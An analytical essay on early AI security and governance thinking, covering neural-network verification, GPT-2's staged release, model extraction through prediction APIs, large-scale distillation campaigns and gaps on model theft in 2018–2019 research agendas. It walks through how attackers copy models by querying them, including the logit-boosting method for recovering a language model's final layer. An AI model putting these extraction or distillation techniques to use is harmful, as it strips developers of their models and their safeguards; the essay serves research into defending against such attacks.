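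According to a more general rule in a note on page 13, AI is likely to do well at a task if there is a perfect simulation of it, quick feedback, or plenty of data on how people do it. Google's VirusTotal gives quick feedback, because anyone can upload a file and see which of more than 60 security tools flag it. The report warned that attackers could use it to train AI to disguise malicious code. The proposal was about defending other people from attacks that use AI, though a developer could have used the same sort of forecasting to estimate when its own models would be worth stealing.

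### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification on every input the specification covers, while testing shows only that it works on the inputs somebody tried. Programmers had verified some complex software by 2018, including the CompCert compiler, which translates programs into machine code, and seL4, the core of an operating system.

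Workshop participants were substantially sceptical about proving properties of AI systems, because modern systems are so complex (p. 81). Brundage and colleagues still listed three properties they might like to prove. A system should attain its specified goals, keep those goals when an adversary tries to change them, and have some limit on how far adversarial inputs can deceive it. They pointed out that the desired properties are often hard to state in advance. A compiler's specification is fairly clear, since the machine code must do what the original program does, but nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a cat looks like.

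Researchers have therefore concentrated on a version of the third property. They take a picture x₀ that the classifier labels correctly and try to prove that it gives the same label to every picture x for which

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. A toy classifier with two pixels shows how such a proof can work. It computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

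h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = 2h₁ − h₂

and answers "cat" if s is above zero. Let the picture be (0.6, 0.4) and let ε be 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.5. It follows that h₁ is at least 0.8 and h₂ is at most 0.4, so s is at least 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2. No permitted change can fool this classifier, and the proof covers infinitely many pictures without testing any of them.

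The bound of 1.2 is pessimistic, because h₁ is lowest when x₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is highest when x₁ is 0.7, and x₁ can't be both. The lowest score an attacker can achieve is 1.4. In a large network, this slack can grow from layer to layer until the method can't prove a true claim. A verifier can split the range of pictures into smaller pieces and check each one, but the number of pieces may become enormous. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The best verifiers for large networks are therefore usually designed to produce only valid proofs, even though they sometimes find no answer.

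An annual competition tracks progress in neural network verification. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The winning tool in 2026 solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Researchers at Stony Brook University came a close second with a verifier they produced in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

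Their results suggest several reasons:

- **Size.** The largest image classifier had 138 million parameters, but it accounted for only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change a single pixel. The two vision transformers, a more modern design, had under 80,000 parameters each.
- **Robustness.** Of the two networks that labelled 83.5% and 57.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, a verifier could certify correct labels under the permitted changes for only 66.0% and 35.5% of photographs.
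- **Time.** The verifier attempted 10,000 proofs for each of six such networks, and failed to finish about 5% of the 60,000 within 1,000 seconds each.
- **Errors in the verifiers.** Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. One unfinished tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

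Language models are even harder to verify. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that can only submit texts and read the answers may have to try them all, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts that are ten words or fragments long. Verifiers can avoid this by looking inside the model or by restricting the texts to a set with a simple structure, but they haven't got very far with large models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified results for the attention mechanism, which controls how a model combines information from different words, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Those results don't come close to proving that the model will never give a harmful answer.

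The workshop's doubts have therefore held up well, at least for complete modern systems. So has Brundage and colleagues' more hopeful view that people could verify some aspects of image classifiers, or components such as hardware and security protocols (p. 82). Verifying components could also help against theft. A proof about a classifier's labels doesn't stop someone from copying its weights, but verified software on the server that stores them could rule out some kinds of break-in. The report mentioned seL4 only as evidence that proofs about complex software were possible, and didn't suggest that developers use anything like it to protect their models.

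## Could restricting publication and access have kept models from attackers?

Red teams, disclosure procedures and proofs may make an AI system harder to attack, but they don't stop anyone from downloading a published system and using it against other people. In the 2018 report's second priority area (pp. 54–55), Brundage and colleagues addressed this problem by asking whether AI researchers, who published most of their work, should sometimes delay or withhold results for security reasons.

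They were wary of their own suggestion because openness lets researchers build on each other's work, and because a company might abuse an exception. In a note on page 55, they wrote that worries about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for more secrecy than security requires, for instance when the real motive is to stay ahead of competitors. They said that anyone who adopts a practice such as responsible disclosure should explain their reasons publicly so that others can judge them. Their model was the debate among biologists over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous in order to understand the threat it poses.

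This is good advice, but outsiders will often struggle to apply it. A company that withholds a model from criminals also withholds it from rivals, so its refusal to publish looks the same whichever group it wants to keep out. In 2023, OpenAI did not disclose the size of its language model GPT-4 or its training methods. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes two reasons from OpenAI's technical report, "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models", but nobody outside the company can tell how much each one counted.

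### Three ways to hold something back

In a pre-publication risk assessment, researchers decide how much to publish by considering what would happen if everyone had a new capability. Computer security researchers already did this in 2018, often publishing a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw exists, instead of a working attack. Brundage and colleagues' example from AI was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which criminals could use for fraud (p. 87). They imagined institutions that would hold back such work until defences were ready, while making sure the researchers still got credit for being first.

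Under central access licensing, the provider keeps the model on its own servers and can limit how fast anyone uses it, which makes the model less useful for sending fraudulent emails in bulk. The provider can also forbid malicious use in its terms, which gives it grounds for legal action (p. 89).

The third proposal was to share hazardous work only within a group of trusted organisations. Companies already exchanged information about cyberattacks this way. Members might share an AI system that is good at hacking, study it together, and publish it later if they concluded it was harmless (pp. 91–92). This would keep some of the benefit of openness, because more people would look for problems.

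All of these proposals fail if the attacker gets the withheld model anyway. Brundage and colleagues took seriously the possibility that attackers would build an equivalent. They asked how long central access could last as computing power and expertise spread (p. 55), and whether people without access could develop the technology on their own (p. 90). They also conceded that model extraction might defeat central access. But they barely considered theft here, although they had warned that capable actors could steal code (p. 59). They described the provider's data centres as "secure" (p. 89) but didn't explain how to secure them. Their security conditions for sharing apply to the organisations that receive a model, and their questions about pre-publication assessment (p. 89) don't cover where a laboratory should keep what it decides not to publish.

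### GPT-2

The first prominent test came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. Three of the six people who wrote the announcement (Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei) had co-written the 2018 report. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes. It published the smallest at once and the others over the next nine months.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Size of the weights at four bytes each |
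|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 0.5 GB |
| May | 355 million | 1.4 GB |
| August | 774 million | 3.1 GB |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6 GB |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained why OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails, and automate abuse on social media. Larger models tended to write more coherent text, so OpenAI wanted to learn from the smaller ones first. It also wanted to give the public time to become a little more skeptical of what they read.

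OpenAI spent part of the nine months watching forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but this had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Nobody there appeared to have written code for spam or phishing. OpenAI gave these findings as one of its reasons for releasing the full model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring would miss governments and sophisticated criminal groups, which don't discuss their plans on public forums.

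OpenAI also tried something like the third proposal, limited sharing. Researchers at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin got early access to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Some signed an agreement and received the model, and OpenAI could also let a partner generate text through a secure interface. Partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially. They had to report on their research every four weeks and submit any paper to OpenAI for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. The published summary of the agreement lists no requirement to store the weights securely, although the 2018 report had proposed roughly that for recipients. The full contract may have included one, and unlimited liability gave partners some reason to be careful.

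The recommendations at the end of OpenAI's report mention theft in a single bullet point, which says that having more partners makes a premature release more likely, "accounting for hacks and leaks". This is a sensible point about sharing, but it doesn't address how to protect the full model on OpenAI's own computers, where it remained throughout.

The omission makes more sense given whom OpenAI thought it could stop. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into people with few skills, moderately able programmers, and "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded groups such as those working for governments. They thought the last group was the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but concluded that staged release would mainly affect the other two. They also wrote that motivated actors could replicate GPT-2 even if OpenAI never released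 it. An intelligence service that can build its own model has little need to steal OpenAI's copy, a 6-gigabyte file.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, soon showed that people without an intelligence service's resources could replicate GPT-2. They published a similar model in August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version, and reportedly used about $50,000 of cloud computing. They wanted to show that anyone with bad intentions could do the same. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and announced that he would publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. So outsiders published an equivalent about six months after OpenAI began withholding the model, and even perfect security couldn't have lengthened that period.

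A leak cut short a later staged release. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights afterwards. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Since Stability AI intended to publish them anyway, it mostly lost time to study and reduce the risks. A developer that meant to withhold its model permanently would have lost much more.

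### Copying a model by querying it

OpenAI chose central access for its next language model, GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In June 2020 it began letting approved customers send text to the model through an online interface and receive text back. OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused GPT-3, which it could not do with users of the published versions of GPT-2.

Central access can make a model harder to obtain but easier to use. Seven months earlier, Solaiman and colleagues had worried that someone would build a convenient public interface for producing text in bulk, because easy tools let unskilled people do harm. Central access also lets outsiders study a model's answers, and a few answers are enough to reveal everything about a simple model.

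Suppose a lender has a logistic regression that takes two numbers, an applicant's income x₁ and debt x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It returns the probability p that the applicant will repay, where

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

A rival wants the three unknown numbers w₁, w₂ and b. He invents three applicants and asks about each:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | log(p / (1 − p)) | Conclusion |
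|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.268941 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731059 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.017986 | −4 | w₂ + b = −4, so w₂ = −3 |

He now has the lender's model, using one more query than the model has inputs. Each query must add new information, though. If he had asked about (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), he would have learned only b and the sum of w₁ and w₂.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried copying logistic regressions with up to 112 inputs by querying them. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a model that was expensive to produce may be just as cheap to copy.

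Rounding the answers gives limited protection. If the lender returned only two decimal places, the rival would calculate weights of 1.99 and −2.90 instead of 2 and −3, and he could get closer with more queries. The more drastic defence is to return only "yes" or "no". Tramèr and colleagues could still produce models that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

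Neural networks are harder to extract because the equations are no longer linear. The attacker must guess the parameters and adjust them until the copy gives the same answers as the original. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters. With 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, their copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. At the same rate, the largest GPT-2 would take 7.5 billion queries.

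The method would probably fail long before its cost became a problem. More precise attacks on neural networks change an input very slightly and measure how the answer changes, but an attacker can't make such small changes to a word. Carlini and colleagues list other obstacles, including the size of modern language models, the limited precision of their published answers, and components such as attention that existing attacks can't handle.

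They did manage to extract part of a large model, though. At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, which can be written as a vector g. Its final layer is a matrix W with one row for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the two,

z = Wg,

to get a score for every possible next word. The vocabulary is much larger than h, and this gives the model away.

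If a model has a vocabulary of three words and h = 2, each answer consists of three scores, so it is a point in three-dimensional space. The final layer computes those scores from only two numbers, so every point lies on the same plane. An attacker who collects enough points will find the plane and conclude that h is 2. The attacker can also work out W from the plane's tilt, except for which pair of axes the model uses on the plane. The same calculation works when h is in the thousands.

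OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely words, but it let customers boost the scores of words they chose. Carlini and colleagues boosted four words at a time into the top five, compared each with a fifth word that they kept as a reference, and subtracted the boost. They could reconstruct the full list of scores by repeating this across the vocabulary.

They recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the exact value of h for $200 and $800, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but did not do so, to protect the weights. One layer is a small part of a model, and they saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer. So the 2018 concession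 about extraction was right for small models, but in 2024 the method still could not recover anything close to the complete weights of a large one.

### Distillation at scale

A competitor may not need a model's weights to copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer gives a strong model many tasks, such as programming problems, and trains a weaker model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The weaker model ends up with different weights and may behave differently on tasks the questions didn't cover, but it only has to become good at the work the developer cares about. The number of answers it needs therefore depends on what the developer wants it to learn, not on how many weights the stronger model has.

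Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, turned out to be the more serious weakness of central access. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could exceed. The speed limits that Brundage and colleagues suggested don't help much against someone who can open thousands of accounts.

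That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, including those three and Alibaba, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). According to the agencies, the companies bought access through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. They also checked the quality of the answers in case the provider had started to tamper with them.

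The agencies recommended that providers subtly change their answers to suspected distillers so that the data becomes less valuable. They also advised providers to look for unusual patterns of use and to share what they find, because a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each of them. These measures all depend on telling distillers from customers. The 2018 report had raised a similar question about how well a provider could judge whether a use is malicious (p. 90).

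It is less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it had saved them time and money. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, since it competes with the accused companies. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Later updates to R1 or V3 may explain this.

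Even with distillation, central access is still of some use against the attackers in the 2018 report. A criminal gang would need a decent model to start from, computers to train it on, and people who know how to train it. The greater danger is that a well-funded laboratory distils a model and then publishes the weights of its own version, as several Chinese companies do. Anthropic argued that such versions are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses like developing biological weapons.

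### Do disclosure rules from software suit AI?

The debate over GPT-2 relied largely on analogies with computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Gokaslan objected that software researchers often wait only about a month, not several, before publishing a flaw. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, defended releasing his team's language model immediately by arguing that researchers need such tools to guard against malicious use, as they do in information security.

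Dafoe and his Oxford colleague Toby Shevlane thought that both sides relied too heavily on the analogy. Their 2020 paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway or who can't use it. It matters most to people who can apply an idea but couldn't have come up with it. What is published also matters, since a scientific insight is most valuable to experts, code to the less skilled, and trained weights to those who can't afford the training.

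Defenders benefit from a publication if they learn something new from it, the problem has a solution, and the solution can reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws largely meet these conditions, and a company can often patch them for all its customers within weeks.

Flaws are harder to fix in other fields. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and fully effective remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

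Shevlane and Dafoe argued that many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses that, like those in locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no update can change. Software that detects fake voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that if they discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

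They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, and accepted that the other benefits of publication might outweigh the added misuse.

The usual argument against restricting publication, made by the Grover team and GPT-2's replicators, was that attackers will build these systems anyway, so secrecy only handicaps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe made the good point in response that governments may be able to build such a system themselves, but publication most helps the many wrongdoers who are less capable.

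A better reply is that some AI flaws can be patched, and that central access has made the patches easier to apply. Carlini and colleagues handled their 2024 attack much as security researchers normally handle a flaw in a website, privately telling the companies they knew to be vulnerable before publishing it. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, and every customer got the new version without installing anything. Another group had discovered the same flaw independently, so keeping quiet would probably not have kept it from attackers for long.

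This reply is convincing for flaws that a provider can fix on its own servers, but much less so for published models that people use against someone else. A developer that publishes the weights of a voice imitator can't recall them, and the people who receive calls made with it have nothing to patch. OpenAI saw little sign that GPT-2 was misused, but that doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI couldn't observe the most capable attackers and GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to write convincing messages consistently. On trained models, Shevlane and Dafoe seem to have the better argument.

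However, their framework leaves out theft. They list three main ways for attackers to get knowledge that a laboratory hasn't published: discovering it themselves, learning it from other attackers, or waiting for another researcher to publish it. Attackers and defenders have equal access to a model whether it is published to everyone or successfully kept from both. After a quiet theft, the attackers have the model, while a bank that must protect its customers from faked calls may never have seen it. For security, that could easily be worse than publication. Withholding a model is therefore a bet that the developer can guard the weights, at least until defenders have had time to prepare.

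## What did early AI governance research agendas ask about secrecy and theft?

In his research agenda of August 2018, Dafoe considered secrecy as a way to stop a leading developer's rivals from catching up, whereas the debate over GPT-2 was about keeping a model away from criminals and propagandists. Concern about rivals is also a reason to worry about theft, since a rival who copies the leader's model catches up almost at once. But Dafoe's questions about secrecy were mostly about when governments might take control of AI research and whether researchers should stop publishing it. The words "theft", "stolen" and "espionage" don't appear in the agenda.

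### The case for keeping a lead

Dafoe's argument takes up one sentence on page 43, in section 6.2. It relies on premises that he discussed nearby or left implicit:

1. Advanced AI could bring great wealth and military power, so companies or countries may race to build it.
2. In a race, there are large gains from being ahead. This tempts everyone to sacrifice other things, such as safety, for speed.
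3. The danger is greatest when the race is close, because a developer with a large lead can afford to be careful.
4. If the leader's capabilities spread to its rivals, the race becomes closer.

He concluded that it would "arguably be preferable" for leaders to take steps to stop their capabilities "from diffusing to others".

Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to test a new system for six months before using it. It can run the tests and still be first. If it publishes its methods and the rival then needs only four months to build an equivalent, the developer will lose its lead before the tests are finished. If the rival steals the weights and has the computers to run them, the developer has no lead at all. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why theft leaves less time for testing than other kinds of diffusion.

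Dafoe had doubts about the third premise. He asked whether it is a robust conclusion that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and cited a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart (p. 44). The argument also assumes that the leader would use its lead to be careful. Someone who distrusts the leader may prefer a closer race, and Dafoe asked how much it matters which country the leader is in and how it is governed (p. 12). Also, if everyone practises secrecy, a leader can't tell how large its lead is and may hurry anyway. Given these objections, the qualifier "arguably" seems about right.

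### Who might close AI research?

Nine questions follow the argument on page 43. The first two cover the models that exist for closing AI research, or assets such as computing power, and their pros and cons. Most of the others are about the state: when it should get involved, what legal tools it could use to control AI companies, how likely it is to "securitize" AI research (treat it as a matter of national security), and how companies and researchers would respond. The last is whether attempts to close off and control other technologies hold any lessons.

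All nine questions are about what the owners of AI research, or their governments, decide to do with it. Dafoe didn't ask whether a developer that stopped publishing could keep out intruders. Research on these questions might well have led to theft, however. A government that treated AI as a military secret would probably demand background checks and isolated computers, and a study of other secret technologies would soon come across espionage. "Closing" an asset could also include securing it.

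This leaves a gap in the argument, because once the leader stops publishing, a rival has a reason to hack its servers or recruit one of its employees. A developer that followed Dafoe's advice would therefore need better security than one that ignored it.

The same gap appears in his discussion of races (pp. 43–45). He introduced a set of questions about how to retain a lead or catch up, but they cover only retaining one. He asked whether a team could do so by closing off its research and whether a state's backing would help. He also suggested studying the nuclear arms race, in which Soviet spies obtained details of the American bomb.

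Dafoe then turned to agreements that might prevent or end a race (pp. 45–47). He thought countries would cooperate more readily if a cheater needed a long time to get ahead, which arms control experts call a long "breakout time". A cheater who can steal a partner's model may need very little time. The most ambitious option he described is an international agency with a monopoly on strategically important AI. Its monopoly would make it an obvious target for thieves. Dafoe wrote that the agency's designers would have to reassure powerful countries and ensure competence and good motives, but he didn't mention guarding its systems. He later wrote that governance institutions should resist "hijacking" (p. 51), but he meant takeover by a dictator or an oppressive majority.

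The agenda's opening scenario may be the clearest example. On page 6, Dafoe imagined a leading laboratory that expects to achieve superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in fields that might include hacking, persuasion and military strategy. He asked which abilities would come first, how to build the system safely, how to deploy it, and what arrangements would keep firms and countries from racing. He did not ask how the laboratory could prevent theft, although it would have something extremely valuable on its computers for months and intelligence services would want it.

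### Smaller traces

Security and secrecy come up briefly in other parts of the agenda. The table lists these passages along with those on diffusion.

| Page | Subject | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 44 | "Insecure compute" | Someone seizes other people's computers |
| 25, 29 | Adversarial attacks | Someone tricks an AI system into misbehaving |
| 28 | "En-masse terrorist hacks" | Terrorists hack self-driving cars |
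| 33 | Verification | Outsiders who check a system learn its owner's technical secrets |
| 40 | Trade secrets | Companies keep innovations to themselves |
| 40 | Trade with China | China uses its market power to extract know-how from Western firms |
| 43 | Diffusion | Rivals acquire the leader's capabilities by some unspecified means |
| 44 | Keeping a lead | A team closes off its research |

The passage on insecure compute comes closest to describing a theft. Dafoe was explaining why AI might improve suddenly, and one reason was "overhang", a stock of some input that lies unused until another input catches up. In a note, he illustrated this by treating progress as the smallest of several inputs:

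progress = min(X, Y, Z)

Dafoe wrote that an "expansionist entity" might seize computing power from people with poor security. Suppose a group's progress equals the smallest of its insight, data and computing power, and it has 1 unit of insight, 5 of data and 2 of computing power. Its progress is 1. A breakthrough that raises insight to 5 raises progress only to 2, because computing power is now the bottleneck. If the group also seizes three units of computing power, progress rises to 5. Dafoe later listed insecure compute among the factors that could affect a race.

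In this warning, as in the similar one in the 2018 report, the thief takes an input to AI. Someone who stole a finished model would benefit from the owner's insight and data without having either.

Theft would also have complicated the measurements that Dafoe proposed in section 2. He wanted researchers to track the inputs to AI by organisation and country, with particular attention to China (p. 22), and then model progress as a function of them. He asked how quickly people could *buy* these assets, and how easily a newcomer could enter the field or leapfrog others (p. 23). An analyst who estimated a country's AI capabilities from its computers and scientists would underestimate them if the country had copied someone else's model.

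In the trade passages of section 5, Dafoe asked to what extent companies patent their AI innovations or keep them as trade secrets, as part of a question about competition. He also mentioned the worry in America and Europe that China was using access to its market to obtain Western technology, and said this was arguably the motive for the Trump administration's trade war. Companies in that position hand over their know-how under pressure, so better security wouldn't prevent the transfer.

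In section 3, on safety, "security" means protection against manipulation, so that a system behaves as intended even when someone attacks it (p. 29). Dafoe also mentioned "boxing" (p. 30), which means confining an AI system so that it can't affect the outside world. Some of the barriers used for this might also keep intruders out.

Dafoe's remark on page 33 concerns a subtler way of losing secrets. If countries agree on safety rules, someone has to check that they comply, and the inspectors may learn how the system works. Dafoe wondered whether developers could separate a machine's goals from its capabilities, so that inspectors could examine its goals without learning much about its capabilities. He recognised that developers have secrets worth protecting, in this case from inspectors they have let in.

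### Other work from the same circle

Dafoe co-wrote another broad survey, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), with his Oxford colleagues Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Carrick Flynn. They asked what governments and others should want from policy if machines were about to become far more intelligent than people. They proposed 12 goals, including AI safety, wide sharing of the benefits and humane treatment of digital minds. None of the goals is about preventing theft, and their discussion doesn't mention theft.

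Several passages in the paper come close to the question of secrecy and theft. The paper warned that developers in a race might neglect safety (p. 7). It said it might become necessary to "strictly suppress the dissemination of dangerous technology or scientific knowledge" (p. 8), and a note suggested that AI researchers might have to consider the strategic effects of their findings instead of prizing openness (p. 21). It also described digital minds as "easily and rapidly copyable" (p. 15), but the concern was that the copies might overwhelm welfare systems and elections.

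There is a reasonable excuse for the omission, since trade secret theft is common and Bostrom and colleagues included only considerations that would deserve more weight than usual if superintelligent AI were coming. But they also wrote that whoever controls the first such system might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else (p. 10). Stealing the system would be one way to gain control of it, so theft would seem to meet their criterion easily.

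*Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* repeatedly describes its list of goals as incomplete. A reader on LessWrong complained in *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* that the paper gave no clear estimate of what share of the important goals it had found. This makes it hard to draw conclusions from what the paper left out.

The annual reports of Dafoe's centre, GovAI, show what its researchers worked on. In the 2018 report, Dafoe summarised ten publications on subjects such as China's AI strategy, experts' forecasts, and whether new weapons favour attackers or defenders. None of the summaries mentions the theft of models or how to secure an AI developer. The topics GovAI listed for 2019 include export controls, technical standards, and the effects of scientific publishing on attack and defence. Export controls and publishing rules govern how technology spreads when its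 owners are willing to share it. For 2020, GovAI listed topics such as cooperative AI and the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to share extremely large profits.

These were small teams, with five full-time researchers in 2018 and a core of nine by 2020. They couldn't have covered everything, so a missing topic doesn't mean they considered and rejected it.

### What an omission can show

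A research agenda may omit a subject because its author never thought of it, considered it unimportant or believed the answer was already known. If theft occurred to Dafoe, he is unlikely to have considered it unimportant, because it would have the same effects he feared from diffusion. He may have seen it as a practical matter for a company's security staff rather than a research question.

Dafoe may also have left the subject to people who knew more about it. He warned on page 3 that he had covered some topics beyond his expertise in less detail than they deserved, and invited experts to write short reviews of neglected ones. He also said in a 2017 talk on AI strategy that people had done a lot of thinking they hadn't yet published. In that talk he covered races, military uses, economics and governance, and mentioned cybersecurity only as a field that AI was likely to transform.

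So the omission is better evidence of what Dafoe was paying attention to than of what he believed. It is still informative because he aimed for wide coverage and included topics such as international tax competition (p. 41) and the possibility that lie detectors would make politics more sincere (p. 37).

### A warning about theft in 2019

Better evidence of what people in the circle believed comes from a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser argued that more people should learn computer security to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCRs). Both worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that helped fund Dafoe's centre, but they weren't writing on its behalf.

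They expected that as AI improved, states and others would mount increasingly sophisticated attacks on the leading projects to steal "AI-related intellectual property". Unless highly skilled security teams stopped them, these attacks would probably do harm in two ways:

- A malicious or careless group might be the first to use extremely powerful AI, because it had stolen the technology.
- Theft might intensify a race between developers, who would then deploy their systems before they had time to make them safe.

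The second point is Dafoe's argument about diffusion, with theft added as the means of diffusion. The first point differs because it depends on who the thief is. Theft by a reckless group could be dangerous even if no other developer was close to the leader.

Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote in a note that a developer with a comfortable lead will probably be more willing to spend time on safety checks if it is confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. Dafoe had listed evaluation time among the likely ingredients of safety (p. 31). He also described the view that making AI safe would be manageable with two extra years and almost impossible without them (p. 32), and on that view a laboratory's security work may contribute as much to safety as its testing.

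The post has weaknesses as evidence. Zabel and Muehlhauser gave no example of anyone stealing an AI system and didn't estimate how likely such theft was. They didn't mention weights, and "intellectual property" could equally mean ideas or code. They were also trying to recruit people, so they had some reason to emphasise the danger.

They described this as "a common view" among people who had studied the strategy and safety of advanced AI for several years, although those people disagreed about the details and about which risks were largest. This was an impression rather than a survey finding, but they were in a good position to form one. Staff at OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and several similar organisations had commented on the post. Dafoe had thanked Muehlhauser on the first page of his agenda, and Bostrom and colleagues had thanked him too.

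The dates partly support the claim. In February 2018, Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. The report on malicious use came out the same month, and Dafoe's agenda followed six months later. At least a few people close to these documents were worried enough about security to try to hire someone, though part of their concern was that research on biological weapons could leak and help terrorists or hostile states.

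Open Philanthropy's search for a security expert had failed by the time of the post, for reasons that may help explain why so few people wrote about the subject. Good security experts could choose among prestigious jobs that paid six or seven figures, and the work at Open Philanthropy didn't match a standard job description. The foundation was also cautious about whom it hired, because that person would learn where the organisations it funded were vulnerable.

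Zabel and Muehlhauser asked readers with a technical background to consider retraining in security. They suggested joining a top security team at a company such as Google, or perhaps a government agency such as the NSA, and later moving to an AI or biosecurity organisation. There, these experts could identify likely attackers and their aims, then choose, install and check the defences. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that about 3 to 15 such experts were needed in 2019, mostly in AI, and that more likely than not over 25 would be needed within ten years. They considered a need for more than 75 plausible if AI projects grew and attacks became much worse.

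One reader told Zabel and Muehlhauser that the post had led him or her to apply for a six-month placement as a security engineer at Google, starting the following Tuesday. Another, who had hired security consultants, objected that finding them was no harder than other hiring if one was prepared to pay perhaps $200 an hour or more. The reply was that Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants without success, and needed someone who could plan for attacks by states and design partly custom defences.

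Another reader, who had once tried to hire a security officer, suspected that training to become good at security was harder than training to become good at machine learning. That reader suggested persuading experienced security people to care about catastrophic risks, but said that many they knew thought such concerns were mistaken. Someone else pointed out that the form for interested security experts required a Google account, which might put off the privacy-conscious people it was meant to attract.

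The discussion was mainly about careers and hiring, with little about how a laboratory should protect a model. The post won a prize from the forum, and later posts on careers and AI strategy linked to it. But the idea took a while to become standard advice. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) came out nearly four years later and recommended the 2019 post as further reading.

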